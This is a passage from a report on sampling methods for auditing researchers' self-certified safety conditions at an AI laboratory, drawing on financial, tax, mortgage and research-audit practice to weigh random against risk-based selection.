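With 5,000 experiments and 50 false certifications, this gives 364, and an exact calculation gives about 363. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes an exact method by Cameron and Baldock that also allows for false alarms. The correction makes a real difference only for short lists:

| Experiments on the list | Clean audits to rule out 1% (95% confidence, 80% sensitivity) | Share of the list |
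|---|---|---|
| 500 | 281 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 363 | 7.3% |
| 50,000 | 372 | 0.7% |

Auditing a fixed percentage therefore gives much less assurance when there are few experiments than when there are many. If 1% of certifications are false, auditing 5% of 500 experiments has a 19% chance of finding at least one false certification, while auditing 5% of 5,000 has an 87% chance. At 50,000 experiments, the chance is practically 100%. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies, advises in *AS 2315* that the number of items being sampled from has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless that number is very small.

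Deterrence depends on the percentage of experiments audited. If the laboratory runs ten times as many experiments and its auditors still open 363, they learn as much as before about the false share, but the chance that any given experiment is audited falls by nine-tenths. A laboratory that wants both to estimate the false share and to deter false certification should calculate the two sample sizes separately and use the larger. For the invented laboratory, with its 40-day penalty, the larger is the 780 audits needed for deterrence.

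It also takes more audits to reach a conclusion about each team than about the laboratory as a whole. If ten teams each certify 500 experiments, the laboratory needs 363 clean audits to show that its overall rate is below 1%, but 2,810 in total to show the same for every team.

### Tolerable error rates in financial audits

Financial auditors use the same formula with looser limits. Before testing whether a company follows one of its own controls, such as approving an invoice before paying it, they set a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control. The PCAOB's examples are 5% or less for heavy reliance and 10% or more for lighter reliance. It accepts 60 items without a failure as adequate evidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

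GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the Government Accountability Office publishes for audits of US federal agencies, starts with 45 items for a 5% tolerable rate at 90% confidence. Auditors may accept no failures in 45 items, one in 78 or two in 105. For checking compliance with laws and contracts, the confidence level depends on how good the agency's own controls are. If they are effective, the auditor may settle for 80% confidence and 32 items, and if they are not, 95% and 58. (The formula gives 59 for the second.)

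A research laboratory shouldn't copy these numbers unchanged. A 5% tolerable rate would allow 250 false certifications a quarter at the invented laboratory. The sample of 45 also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the sample has to rise to 57. The PCAOB calls the danger that auditors overlook an error "nonsampling risk", and believes that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That is plausible for a missing signature on an invoice, but less so for forbidden data in an unregistered dataset, where the evidence may not exist.

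Two of GAO's rules guard against temptations that research auditors would also face. The first temptation is to keep sampling after a bad result. GAO tells auditors who find too many failures not to enlarge the sample and then evaluate it with the same table. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, auditors have a 10% chance of finding no failures in 45 items and wrongly passing the control. If auditors who found one failure could extend the sample to 78 items and pass the control when they found no more, the chance of wrongly passing it would rise to 14%.

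Auditors should not skip an experiment because its records are missing. Both GAO and the PCAOB generally count an item that the auditor cannot examine as a failure, unless other evidence can replace the missing records. GAO allows a substitute when the test does not apply to the selected item, such as a properly voided check. Similarly, an AI laboratory could replace an experiment cancelled before it started. But if the network logs of a finished run are missing, the laboratory should count the certification as unsupported, because otherwise someone could pass the audit by deleting the logs.

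### Estimating the rate when auditors make mistakes

Once auditors find some false certifications, the laboratory will want to estimate how many there are. If auditors find the usual four in 250 audits, the observed rate is 1.6%. Dividing that by the 80% sensitivity gives an estimated true rate of 2%.

False alarms push the estimate the other way. Auditors who condemn some true certifications will report a rate made up of two parts:

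reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose auditors flag six of 250 certifications (2.4%) and have a false-alarm rate of 1%. The corrected estimate is (2.4% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 1.8%. Its standard error, the typical error from sampling alone, is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

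The correction works badly when the false-alarm rate is close to the true rate. If both are 2%, auditors will flag about nine of 250 certifications on average, and five of those nine will be true certifications flagged by mistake. In an unlucky quarter, auditors might flag only four, and the corrected rate would be −0.5%. Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, but this can make a badly measured rate look like a good result.

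A small error in the false-alarm rate can also greatly change the answer. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies and found 50 positives, or 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw results. The test had given two false alarms among 401 samples known to be negative. That is a rate of 0.5%, but with so few false alarms, the real rate could easily have been over 1.5%, which would explain every positive. Their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from zero to 1.8%.

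*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives another example, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Corrected for test errors, the estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 people known to be uninfected.

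False alarms can also make it hard for a clean population to pass. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates the effect for a tapeworm infection, using a test with a 2% false-alarm rate. Officials want 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people are infected. In a region with no infection, a sample of 500 would give them that confidence only 33% of the time, and a sample of 2,500 would do so 79% of the time.

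A laboratory's best remedy is to reduce false alarms before estimating anything. A second auditor could re-examine every flagged certification and ask the researcher for an explanation. With only about nine flags in 250 audits, this takes little time. If it removes nearly all the false alarms, the only correction left is to divide the flagged rate by the sensitivity.

To measure sensitivity, the laboratory could give auditors certifications it already knows to be false, without telling them which ones. If they recognise 80 out of 100, their sensitivity is probably between 72% and 88%. At 72%, the laboratory would need 415 clean audits to rule out a 1% false share, instead of the 373 it would need at 80%. The planted cases need to be as hard to recognise as real ones, because easy cases would make the auditors look better than they are.

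A laboratory could also have an AI model read the records of all 5,000 experiments. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Because a model can grade so many cases, the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the calibration set, the cases that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues recommend that people grade a few cases of each kind first, then grade more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty.

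When false certifications are rare, grading mainly true ones makes the corrected rate more precise. Suppose the AI reviewer has 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, 2% of certifications are false, and people can grade 400 calibration cases. The standard error of the corrected rate is 1.25 percentage points if half of those cases are true certifications and 0.93 points if 380 are, which is still nearly half of the rate itself. Having people check the flags is again better, because the reviewer would flag about 178 of the 5,000 experiments, and people could separate the 80 false certifications from the 98 false alarms with less work than the 250 audits would take.

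The calibration may not hold from one team to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, which is the denominator of the correction. Halving this difference quadruples the variance of the estimate. On a set of biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Using a single calibration for both models can reverse which of them appears more accurate. At a laboratory, auditors might recognise 80% of false certifications from a team with complete logs and 40% from a team whose logs have gaps. If 2% of each team's certifications are false and the laboratory assumes 80% sensitivity for both, the team with the worse logs will appear to have a rate of 1%.

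### Runs, configurations, projects and researchers

So far, an "experiment" has meant one signed certification. But a researcher may sign once for a configuration and then launch 400 runs from it, each with slightly different settings. Suppose 5,000 runs come from 1,000 configurations, and one configuration, with 400 runs, left internet access open. Then 8% of the runs are falsely certified, but only 0.1% of the configurations are. The first figure measures how much activity broke the rules, and the second measures how often people signed a false certification.

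The signature is the natural unit to sample for deterrence, because researchers decide whether to tell the truth when they sign. If auditors sample runs instead, a signature covering 400 runs is far more likely to be audited than a signature covering one. Runs may be the better unit for measuring exposure to harm. Sampling projects or researchers suits questions about training, such as how many people have misunderstood a condition. Auditors should choose the unit before drawing the sample, because afterwards a manager could pick whichever unit gives the lowest rate.

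Auditors may want to examine several runs from the same project because learning its code and finding its logs takes time. But runs that share code and people tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth audit in a project adds less information than the first. Stevenson expresses the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of audits in each project, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a project are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different projects, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the size of an equally informative sample of unrelated experiments. In one of Stevenson's examples, a charity wants to know how many households still use the stoves it gave them. If it visits 75 households in each village and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 15.8. The charity then needs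 96 villages, or 7,200 households, instead of about 450 unrelated households.

If the invented laboratory took ten experiments from each of 25 projects, also with a ρ of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. Its 250 audits would give about as much information as 89 unrelated ones. If all 250 were clean, the laboratory could rule out a false share above about 4%, instead of 1.5%.

Auditing several experiments per project can still save time. Suppose an auditor needs one day to learn a project and half a day for each audit. In 250 working days, auditors could do one audit in each of 167 projects. They could also do three in each of 100 projects, which would be as informative as 214 unrelated audits, or ten in each of about 42, which would be as informative as 149. Three per project is the best of these choices.

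When auditors draw experiments at random from the full list, a hundred false certifications from one faulty template are as likely to be sampled as a hundred from unconnected people, so the shared cause doesn't distort the estimate for that quarter. Predicting the next quarter is harder, because fixing the template could remove all hundred.

Where a design effect is hard to calculate, the uncertainty can be estimated by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, uses this method for the rate of similar pairs of comments, corrected for the errors of the classifier that marked them. It draws 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, recalculates the corrected rate, and does this 10,000 times. Each paper's comments stay together, and the classifier's error rates are varied too. A laboratory could resample projects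 in the same way, but the method doesn't work if the audits found no problems, because every resample will also contain none.

### Recovering the overall rate from unequal selection

Auditors can give some experiments a higher chance of selection and still estimate the overall rate of false certification, as long as they know each experiment's chance. They weight each finding by one divided by that chance. For example, a false certification found in an experiment with a one-in-45 chance of selection counts as 45 in the estimated total for the full list.

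Suppose a laboratory marks 500 of its 5,000 experiments as risky. It audits 150 of them, or 30%, and 100 of the remaining 4,500, or one in 45. Auditors recognise nine false certifications in the risky group and one among the rest. The raw rate is 10 out of 250, or 4%, about twice what the laboratory should report. After weighting for the different sampling rates, the nine represent an estimated 30 false certifications and the one represents 45, making 75 out of 5,000, or 1.5%. Dividing by the audit's 80% sensitivity gives about 1.9%.

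More than half of that estimate rests on a single finding. If the auditors had found none in the larger group, the corrected estimate would have been about 0.8%, and if they had found two it would have been 3%. Concentrating audits on risky experiments makes the overall rate less certain unless the other experiments still receive a fair number. An experiment with no chance of selection has no weight at all, which is a statistical reason to keep a random floor. (Whether risk scores pick the right experiments is a separate question.)

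Edwards and colleagues show that weights and the correction for errors can be combined. They weighted the women who took the HIV test to represent those who had refused, then applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. If error rates differ between groups, as is likely at a laboratory that keeps better logs for its riskier work, each group needs its own correction.

### Sampling by amount

Accountants use a form of unequal selection called monetary-unit sampling, which gives larger transactions a higher chance of being examined. The auditor samples individual dollars and examines the whole transaction that contains each one. The usual method starts at a random point and takes dollars at a fixed interval, so a transaction larger than the interval is always selected. GAO's auditors use monetary-unit sampling when they expect 10% or fewer of the items to contain errors.

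To estimate the total error, the auditor works out what fraction of each sampled item is wrong. If an invoice for $1,000 should have been for $600, the fraction is 40%. For items smaller than the interval, the auditor adds up these fractions and multiplies the sum by the interval. The auditor then adds the actual errors in larger items, since all of those have been examined.

An AI laboratory could use hours of computing time in place of dollars. If its 5,000 experiments used one million GPU-hours (an hour on one graphics processor), 250 selections give an interval of 4,000 GPU-hours. A run of 4,000 hours or more is certain to be audited, a 200-hour run has a 5% chance, and a 20-hour run has a 0.5% chance. If auditors find that two small runs and one 10,000-hour run were falsely certified, the projected total of falsely certified computing is 2 × 4,000 + 10,000 = 18,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8%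 of all computing, before any allowance for cases the auditors missed.

Favoring experiments that use more computing when choosing which to audit suits risks that grow with computing, such as accidentally training a large model on its written reasoning. It works poorly for the risks of internet access, because a ten-minute job with an open connection can do serious harm and would almost never be selected.

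### The mortgage examiners' rule

US mortgage lenders must report details of their loan applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Like self-certifying researchers, they describe their own activity, and government examiners check a sample against the underlying files. The FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, published sample sizes and the number of errors at which a lender must correct its data (FFIEC, 2017).

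For a lender reporting between 501 and 100,000 applications, examiners draw 79 at random and check 35 of them first. They count errors separately for each field, such as the loan amount or the applicant's race, and check the other 44 files only if some field has two or more errors. If a field has four or more errors in the full sample, the lender must correct that field in its entire register and submit it again. In one of FFIEC's examples, examiners find errors about race in two of the first 35 files and two of the other 44, so the lender must correct the race fields for all 1,000 entries in its register.

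Four errors in 79 files is 5.1%, but the rule does not reliably catch a lender with a 5% error rate. For a single field, the chances are:

| True error rate | Examiners stop after 35 files | Lender must resubmit | Must resubmit, if examiners recognise 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 85% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 10% | 12% | 86% | 75% |

The two stages save work where records are good, since examiners can usually finish after 35 files. But some bad registers also pass at the first stage. A lender with errors in 5% of a field has a 47% chance of doing so.

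A research division that self-certifies 1,000 experiments a quarter could follow the same procedure, treating each signed statement as a field. Auditors draw 79 experiments and check 35 of them. If they find two false statements of the same kind, say about safeguards, they check the other 44. If the total for that statement reaches four, the division itself has to recheck the statement against the logs for all 1,000 experiments and sign again. Five such divisions would need between 175 and 395 audits a quarter.

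Counting by statement is more lenient than counting by certification. If each of four statements is false 3% of the time, independently of the others, 11.5% of certifications contain at least one false statement. Mortgage examiners once used both counts. According to Banking Exchange's *Parsing CFPB's HMDA resubmission guidelines*, a lender with fewer than 100,000 transactions had to resubmit its data if 10% of sampled entries contained any error or 5% had an error in the same field. The 2017 guidelines dropped the limit on entries with any error, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FFIEC Issues HMDA Examiner Transaction Testing Guidelines*. This spares lenders from correcting the whole register because of scattered small mistakes. A laboratory, however, may care more about whether the whole certification was true.

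FFIEC also ignores some small differences, such as an application date that is off by three days or less. A laboratory could similarly ignore a wrong start time but not an open internet connection. Even when the number of errors is below the threshold, examiners may require corrections if the errors would make the data unreliable, and they may require a lender to change its procedures after any error that could recur. A laboratory needs similar discretion. One false statement about internet access should make a division check its other sandboxes, whatever the error count.

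The thresholds are too loose for the invented laboratory. If auditors recognised 80% of the errors, a division where 2% of safeguards statements were false would have to recheck them in only about one calendar quarter in 40. A stricter rule for the whole laboratory could require a full recheck when auditors find two or more false certifications in 250 audits. This rule would trigger a recheck 91% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and 26% of the time if it were 0.5%.

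## Choosing what to audit by lot or by risk score

At the hypothetical laboratory, 98 of every 100 audits chosen by lot examine a true certification. Choosing by risk score should find more false certifications with the same effort, if the score predicts them better than chance.

Ordinary audit records are a poor test of that, because nobody knows what auditors would have found in the cases they left alone. Researchers can instead take a random sample in which auditors examined every case, suppose that only a few could be opened, and compare what auditors would have found under different selection rules. The US tax agency has an unusually large stock of random audits.

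### Random audits at the US tax agency

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program, which began with about 45,000 individual tax returns for 2001. It sorts returns into groups by features such as income and self-employment, then draws at random within each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers a few issues. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the yearly sample was 12,500 to 14,200 returns from 2007 to 2014 and has since fallen to about 4,000.

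The IRS uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time, which it projected at $688 billion for 2021. The audits also show that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when employers or other third parties also report most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. Researchers at an AI laboratory are probably also more accurate about facts that can be checked against a network log.

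Even line-by-line audits miss a great deal. For 2014 to 2016, IRS examiners detected $145 billion a year in underreporting by individuals. The IRS then compared different examiners' results on similar items and estimated that a hypothetical best examiner would have found $278 billion a year. By that estimate, the examiners' sensitivity, measured in dollars, was about 52%. GAO notes that the method leaves out anything that every examiner overlooks. A laboratory could compare its own auditors in this way, but each would need a fair number of similar cases. The IRS generally requires 15 returns per examiner with the same kind of income.

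The IRS also uses its random audits to train a risk score, because its ordinary audits cover only returns that already looked suspicious. The Discriminant Function system scores returns by how likely an audit is to produce a significant adjustment, and returns with high scores are more likely to face an ordinary audit.

The IRS stopped collecting fresh random audit data in the 1990s. It came under pressure to end the program's predecessor after a 1995 congressional hearing about the burden on taxpayers, and it resumed random audits under the new name about a decade later. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) argues that the ageing formulas probably sent more auditors to compliant people and brought in less revenue. GAO's *Tax Administration*, written during the first new round of audits, reports that the IRS's last detailed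 study of compliance dated from the late 1980s.

Random audits are expensive for both sides. GAO estimated that field audits opened in 2007 and 2008 cost the IRS $2,278 on average, against $274 for an audit by mail. A later study, which TribLive describes, estimated that an in-person audit takes just under 30 hours, costs $5,900, and brings in $14,200 in tax. These averages cover all such audits, and line-by-line audits probably cost more. Taxpayers who made no mistake still have to find documents and often pay an accountant, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service wants Congress to compensate them. A laboratory can reduce this burden by having auditors work from the logs and contact the researcher only when something doesn't match.

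### Tax audits as a bandit problem

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could both find underpaid tax and measure the tax gap. They treated choosing which returns to audit as a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns what a slot machine pays only by playing it, and so has to divide the money between machines that have paid well and untried ones. In the tax version, each return is a machine, and the payout is the tax that an audit would add. Henderson and colleagues also required an unbiased estimate of the average payout across all returns, including unaudited ones.

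The two goals conflict. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted payouts brings in the most money this year but says little about the rest. Their algorithm, Adaptive Bin Sampling, makes the compromise adjustable:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts the payout from each return.
2. A formula converts the predictions into weights, keeping their order. One setting controls how steeply the weights rise, from nearly equal weights to weights concentrated on the riskiest returns.
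3. The algorithm groups returns with similar weights into bins, and gives each bin a chance of selection in proportion to its average weight.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin and then picks a return at random from that bin.
5. When the results arrive, it divides each one by that return's chance of selection to estimate the total, and retrains the model.

Suppose a laboratory's bins hold 4,000, 800 and 200 experiments, with average weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Out of 100 audits, about 10, 30 and 60 go to the three bins, so each experiment has a 0.25%, 3.75% or 30% chance of an audit, depending on its bin. Any experiment can be audited, and the auditors know the odds for each.

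Henderson and colleagues tested the algorithm on National Research Program audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the sample as if it were the whole population. Every year, each method selected 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 items of information about each return. Results arrived a year late, so every method began with two years of random picks. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times on different subsets of the data.

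| Selection method | Underpaid tax found | Audits finding under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 9% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 8% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31% |
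| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 38% | 0.6% | 25% |

Bias here is the average error over the 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation between runs. All the methods that used predictions found more than three times as much tax as random selection. Adaptive Bin Sampling found about 5% less than the best method and removed nearly all the bias.

Its estimates were very scattered, though. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31% for the revenue setting, 19% for taking only the highest predictions, and 10% for the version with a 10% random share. The last two give steadier estimates because they apply the prediction model to every return, audited or not. A laboratory that wanted the closest guess for one quarter would do best with the 10% random share. Henderson and colleagues consider its bias unacceptable for many public purposes.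 Bias is also a practical concern because scatter averages out over several years, while a biased estimate can stay wrong in the same direction without anyone noticing.

A replay also can't show how taxpayers would react to the algorithm, since no taxpayer in 2012 could respond to what it would have picked in 2010. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions might do much worse once people had learned which returns the algorithm ignores.

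### What the score should predict

The model in the bandit study predicted dollars of underpaid tax. For claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, the IRS's main selection program had the narrower target of overclaimed credits.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't collect information on race. They worked from about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, inferring race from names and neighbourhoods. A large disparity remained when they compared credit claimants only with each other. To find out why, they replayed different selection rules on random audits of claimants, always selecting 1.45% of them:

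| Selection rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not part of the replay |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. A score aimed at credits tends to select returns with mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these mistakes are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. A score aimed at all underreporting tends to select people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Switching to the second score would raise the share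 of audits involving such income from 3% to 93%.

A laboratory faces the same choice when it trains a risk score. If the score predicts any false statement, auditors will mostly visit teams that make common small mistakes, perhaps new employees or groups without their own engineers. A score that predicts potential harm would select different teams, and auditors would probably do fewer, slower audits. Before adopting either score, the laboratory should test it on past random audits to see which teams it selects.

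Audits may also do more good in some places than in others, even where the risk is the same. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can inspect fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One of its programs allocated some inspections at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel measure their effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). They found that an inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning models, they estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many.

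That is encouraging for a laboratory, since it is much easier to predict where harm is likely than how much harm an audit would prevent. The laboratory could also audit experiments sooner when their models are about to reach users.

The score's inputs also matter. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses dangerous firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reporting. A score built on researchers' answers to a certification form could likewise miss experiments whose forms were filled in inaccurately.

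### A simulation of audits in academic research

Scientists face a temptation closer to that of an AI researcher, because careful work slows them down. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 research groups competing to publish. Each has an effort level from 1 to 100. Lower effort leaves time to test more hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true, but also produces more false positives:

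chance of a false positive = 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × effort)

All groups start at an effort of 75, which gives a 5% chance of a false positive. In each cycle, one of the older groups closes, and a group with many positive results founds a new one that inherits its effort level, occasionally with a small change. Low-effort groups publish more and so found more new groups. Without audits, 99.8% of the simulations collapsed, with effort at its minimum and a 67% chance of a false positive.

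Barnett and colleagues then added audits of randomly chosen groups with at least 50 papers. Auditors see a group's true record and close the group if it is in the worst third. Audited groups raise their effort by five points, and so do the groups they descend from or have founded. When the audits covered 1.35% of all papers, 71% of simulations avoided the collapse, and at 1.94% of papers, 95% did. Changing the assumptions at the lower audit rate had large effects:

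| Change to the simulation | Runs that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| Effort rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| Auditors never close a group | 90% |
| No change | 71% |
| Only related groups raise their effort | 43% |
| Groups become eligible after 25 papers | 40% |
| Effort rises by 10 points instead of 5 | 9% |
| Only the audited group raises its effort | 5% |
| Nobody raises their effort | 0.4% |
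| All groups start at an effort of 50 or 10 | 0% |

Closing bad groups did not help in this model. Nearly all the benefit came from assuming that audited groups and their relatives would take more care, and the simulation cannot test that assumption. Large improvements backfired because the reformed groups published too little to compete. An AI developer that audits certifications while promoting people for the number of experiments they run should expect the same tension. The last row is also discouraging for a laboratory where careless certification is already normal.

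At the higher rate, the audits would cost about $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for the 94,000 papers that NIH funding produces annually. This assumes that one auditor spends a month on every ten papers, so auditing a group with 50 papers would cost about $44,000. In a separate version, auditors made fewer visits and looked only for visible mistakes, and false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers.

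Each audit covers a group's entire record, so the 1.94% is not comparable to 5% coverage at the invented laboratory. It is closer to choosing a few teams by lot and reviewing all of each team's past work. This approach would suit a laboratory where habits spread within teams. Halving the number of papers required for eligibility made the simulated audits less effective, because auditors closed some good groups after a run of bad luck.

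### Risk signals and secrecy

For machine learning experiments, the most useful risk signals would come from independent records. They include a request for an exception to the default network block, a dataset no earlier job had used, a change to the safeguards after the researcher signed, and gaps in the logs. A project that reviewers had delayed or refused should also get a high score, because its researchers gain the most from avoiding another review.

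The laboratory should score the complete list of experiments after the list has closed. The IRS used AI to vet 282,884 returns for 2021 from partnerships with over $10 million in assets and picked 82 to audit, according to CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026). It ran the model only once, so it never considered the returns that came in afterwards. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits* reports that 92% of the first 36 audits to close changed nothing. The share was 47% for audits of all partnership returns for 2021, according to TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

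The 92% figure may fall, because 43 audits were still open and examiners probably close the uneventful ones first. It is also hard to interpret, because either the model selected honest partnerships or the examiners missed the errors in some very complicated returns. A laboratory could distinguish between these explanations by planting certifications it knows to be false among those it audits, as it would to measure sensitivity.

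The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential. It showed them to some of the race study's researchers, but Elzayn and colleagues could not publish details that would help taxpayers manipulate their chances of being audited. The government discloses some inputs, such as child custody records, and states that it ignores race and place of residence. A laboratory could likewise tell researchers which records feed the score and which personal characteristics it leaves out, while keeping the weights secret.

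Secrecy would be harder to maintain in a laboratory, where colleagues talk about who has been audited and the people best able to build the score may also self-certify experiments. A fixed cutoff is particularly easy to work out. Drawing at random among high-scoring experiments, as Adaptive Bin Sampling does, makes the pattern harder to infer.

A random draw can be public, but people have to trust it. The IRS's National Research Program selected for audit the returns of James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had attacked. The inspector general's review found flaws in the selection process but no political motive, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA finds IRS audit selection process flawed but not politically motivated* (2022). A draw that anyone can repeat would settle suspicions of targeting much faster than such a review.

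### Dividing 400 audits

Suppose a laboratory can do 400 audits a quarter. Its risk score marks 500 of its 5,000 experiments as risky. Of the 100 false certifications, 40 are among the marked experiments and 60 are among the other 4,500. Auditors first draw a set minimum number of experiments at random from all 5,000, then use the remaining audits on randomly chosen marked experiments.

The laboratory also has a problem that did not appear in the data behind its risk score. A new version of some shared reward code now reads the model's written reasoning in 50 further experiments, none of which are marked.

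| By lot | By score | Usual false certifications caught | Detection probability, marked | Detection probability, unmarked | Typical error in the estimated false share | Chance of catching the new fault at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 25.6 | 64% | 0% | no estimate | 0% |
| 100 | 300 | 20.8 | 50% | 1.6% | 1.2 points | 55% |
| 200 | 200 | 16.0 | 35% | 3.2% | 0.9 points | 80% |
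| 300 | 100 | 11.2 | 21% | 4.8% | 0.7 points | 91% |
| 400 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.8 points | 96% |

(The estimate excludes the new fault and weights each finding by its chance of selection.)

If auditors choose experiments only by risk score and none at random, they catch the most false certifications of the familiar kind but never see a new kind of fault that the score rates as safe. Retraining the score won't help. Auditors don't open the affected experiments, so the training data includes no findings about them, and the next version of the score rates them as safe again. Meanwhile, every finding among the experiments flagged by the score seems to confirm that it is working.

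Every 100 audits moved from selection by risk score to selection by lottery reduced the number of findings by about five. The first 100 help the most, since they raise the chance of catching the new fault from zero to 55% and make an overall estimate possible. Moving more than 300 adds little and makes the estimate slightly worse, because marked experiments vary more and so benefit from some extra auditing.

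Deterrence depends on keeping the scores secret. With the 40-day penalty, deterring a researcher who would gain five days requires a detection probability above 12.5%. Under an even split, anyone who knows that their experiment is unmarked faces only 3.2%. But researchers who cannot tell whether their experiment is marked should expect the average detection rate for all false certifications, which is 16%. The laboratory can then deter false certification with 400 audits instead of the 780 that random selection would require. Some people will still guess correctly that their small, dull experiment has a low score.

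An even split therefore looks like a reasonable start for this laboratory. With 300 audits by lot, the average detection probability would drop to 11.2%, which is too low. The choice also depends on how well the score identifies false certifications. If the marked group contained only 20 of the 100 false certifications, the even split would catch 9.6 and would no longer deter, though it would still catch more than a pure lottery.

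The IRS uses a similar mixture. Its research sample for 2021 had 1,500 returns drawn from the whole population and 2,500 chosen because an audit was likely to change the tax owed by a large amount. For the 1,500, it uses AI to group returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of noncompliance that are new or not seen recently, then draws at random from each group. A laboratory could similarly give experiments with unfamiliar code, models or tools a higher chance of selection in the random part of its sample, as long as every experiment keeps some chance.

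The research program's sample of returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit has shrunk from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500, which makes estimates for that group less certain. GAO also found that the IRS had no written plan for when to update the selection models and no performance targets for them. Fewer staff are now available to do this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

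A laboratory would struggle to train its risk score on random audits alone, as the IRS does, because 200 random audits would turn up only about three false certifications of the usual kind a quarter. The laboratory will have to train the score on risk-selected audits too, and Henderson and colleagues found that including such data improved their predictions. It is then best to keep the random findings for testing the score. If random audits keep turning up false certifications that were scored as safe, the laboratory should retrain the score and enlarge the random floor until the audits stop finding them.

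## Field experiments that changed the chance of an audit

To learn how people respond to the chance of an audit, researchers have to change that chance for one group, leave a similar group alone, and compare what the two groups do. Replaying old audits cannot show this. Economists have run such experiments with taxpayers in Minnesota and Denmark, village road builders in Indonesia, local governments in Brazil and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

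### Warning taxpayers in advance

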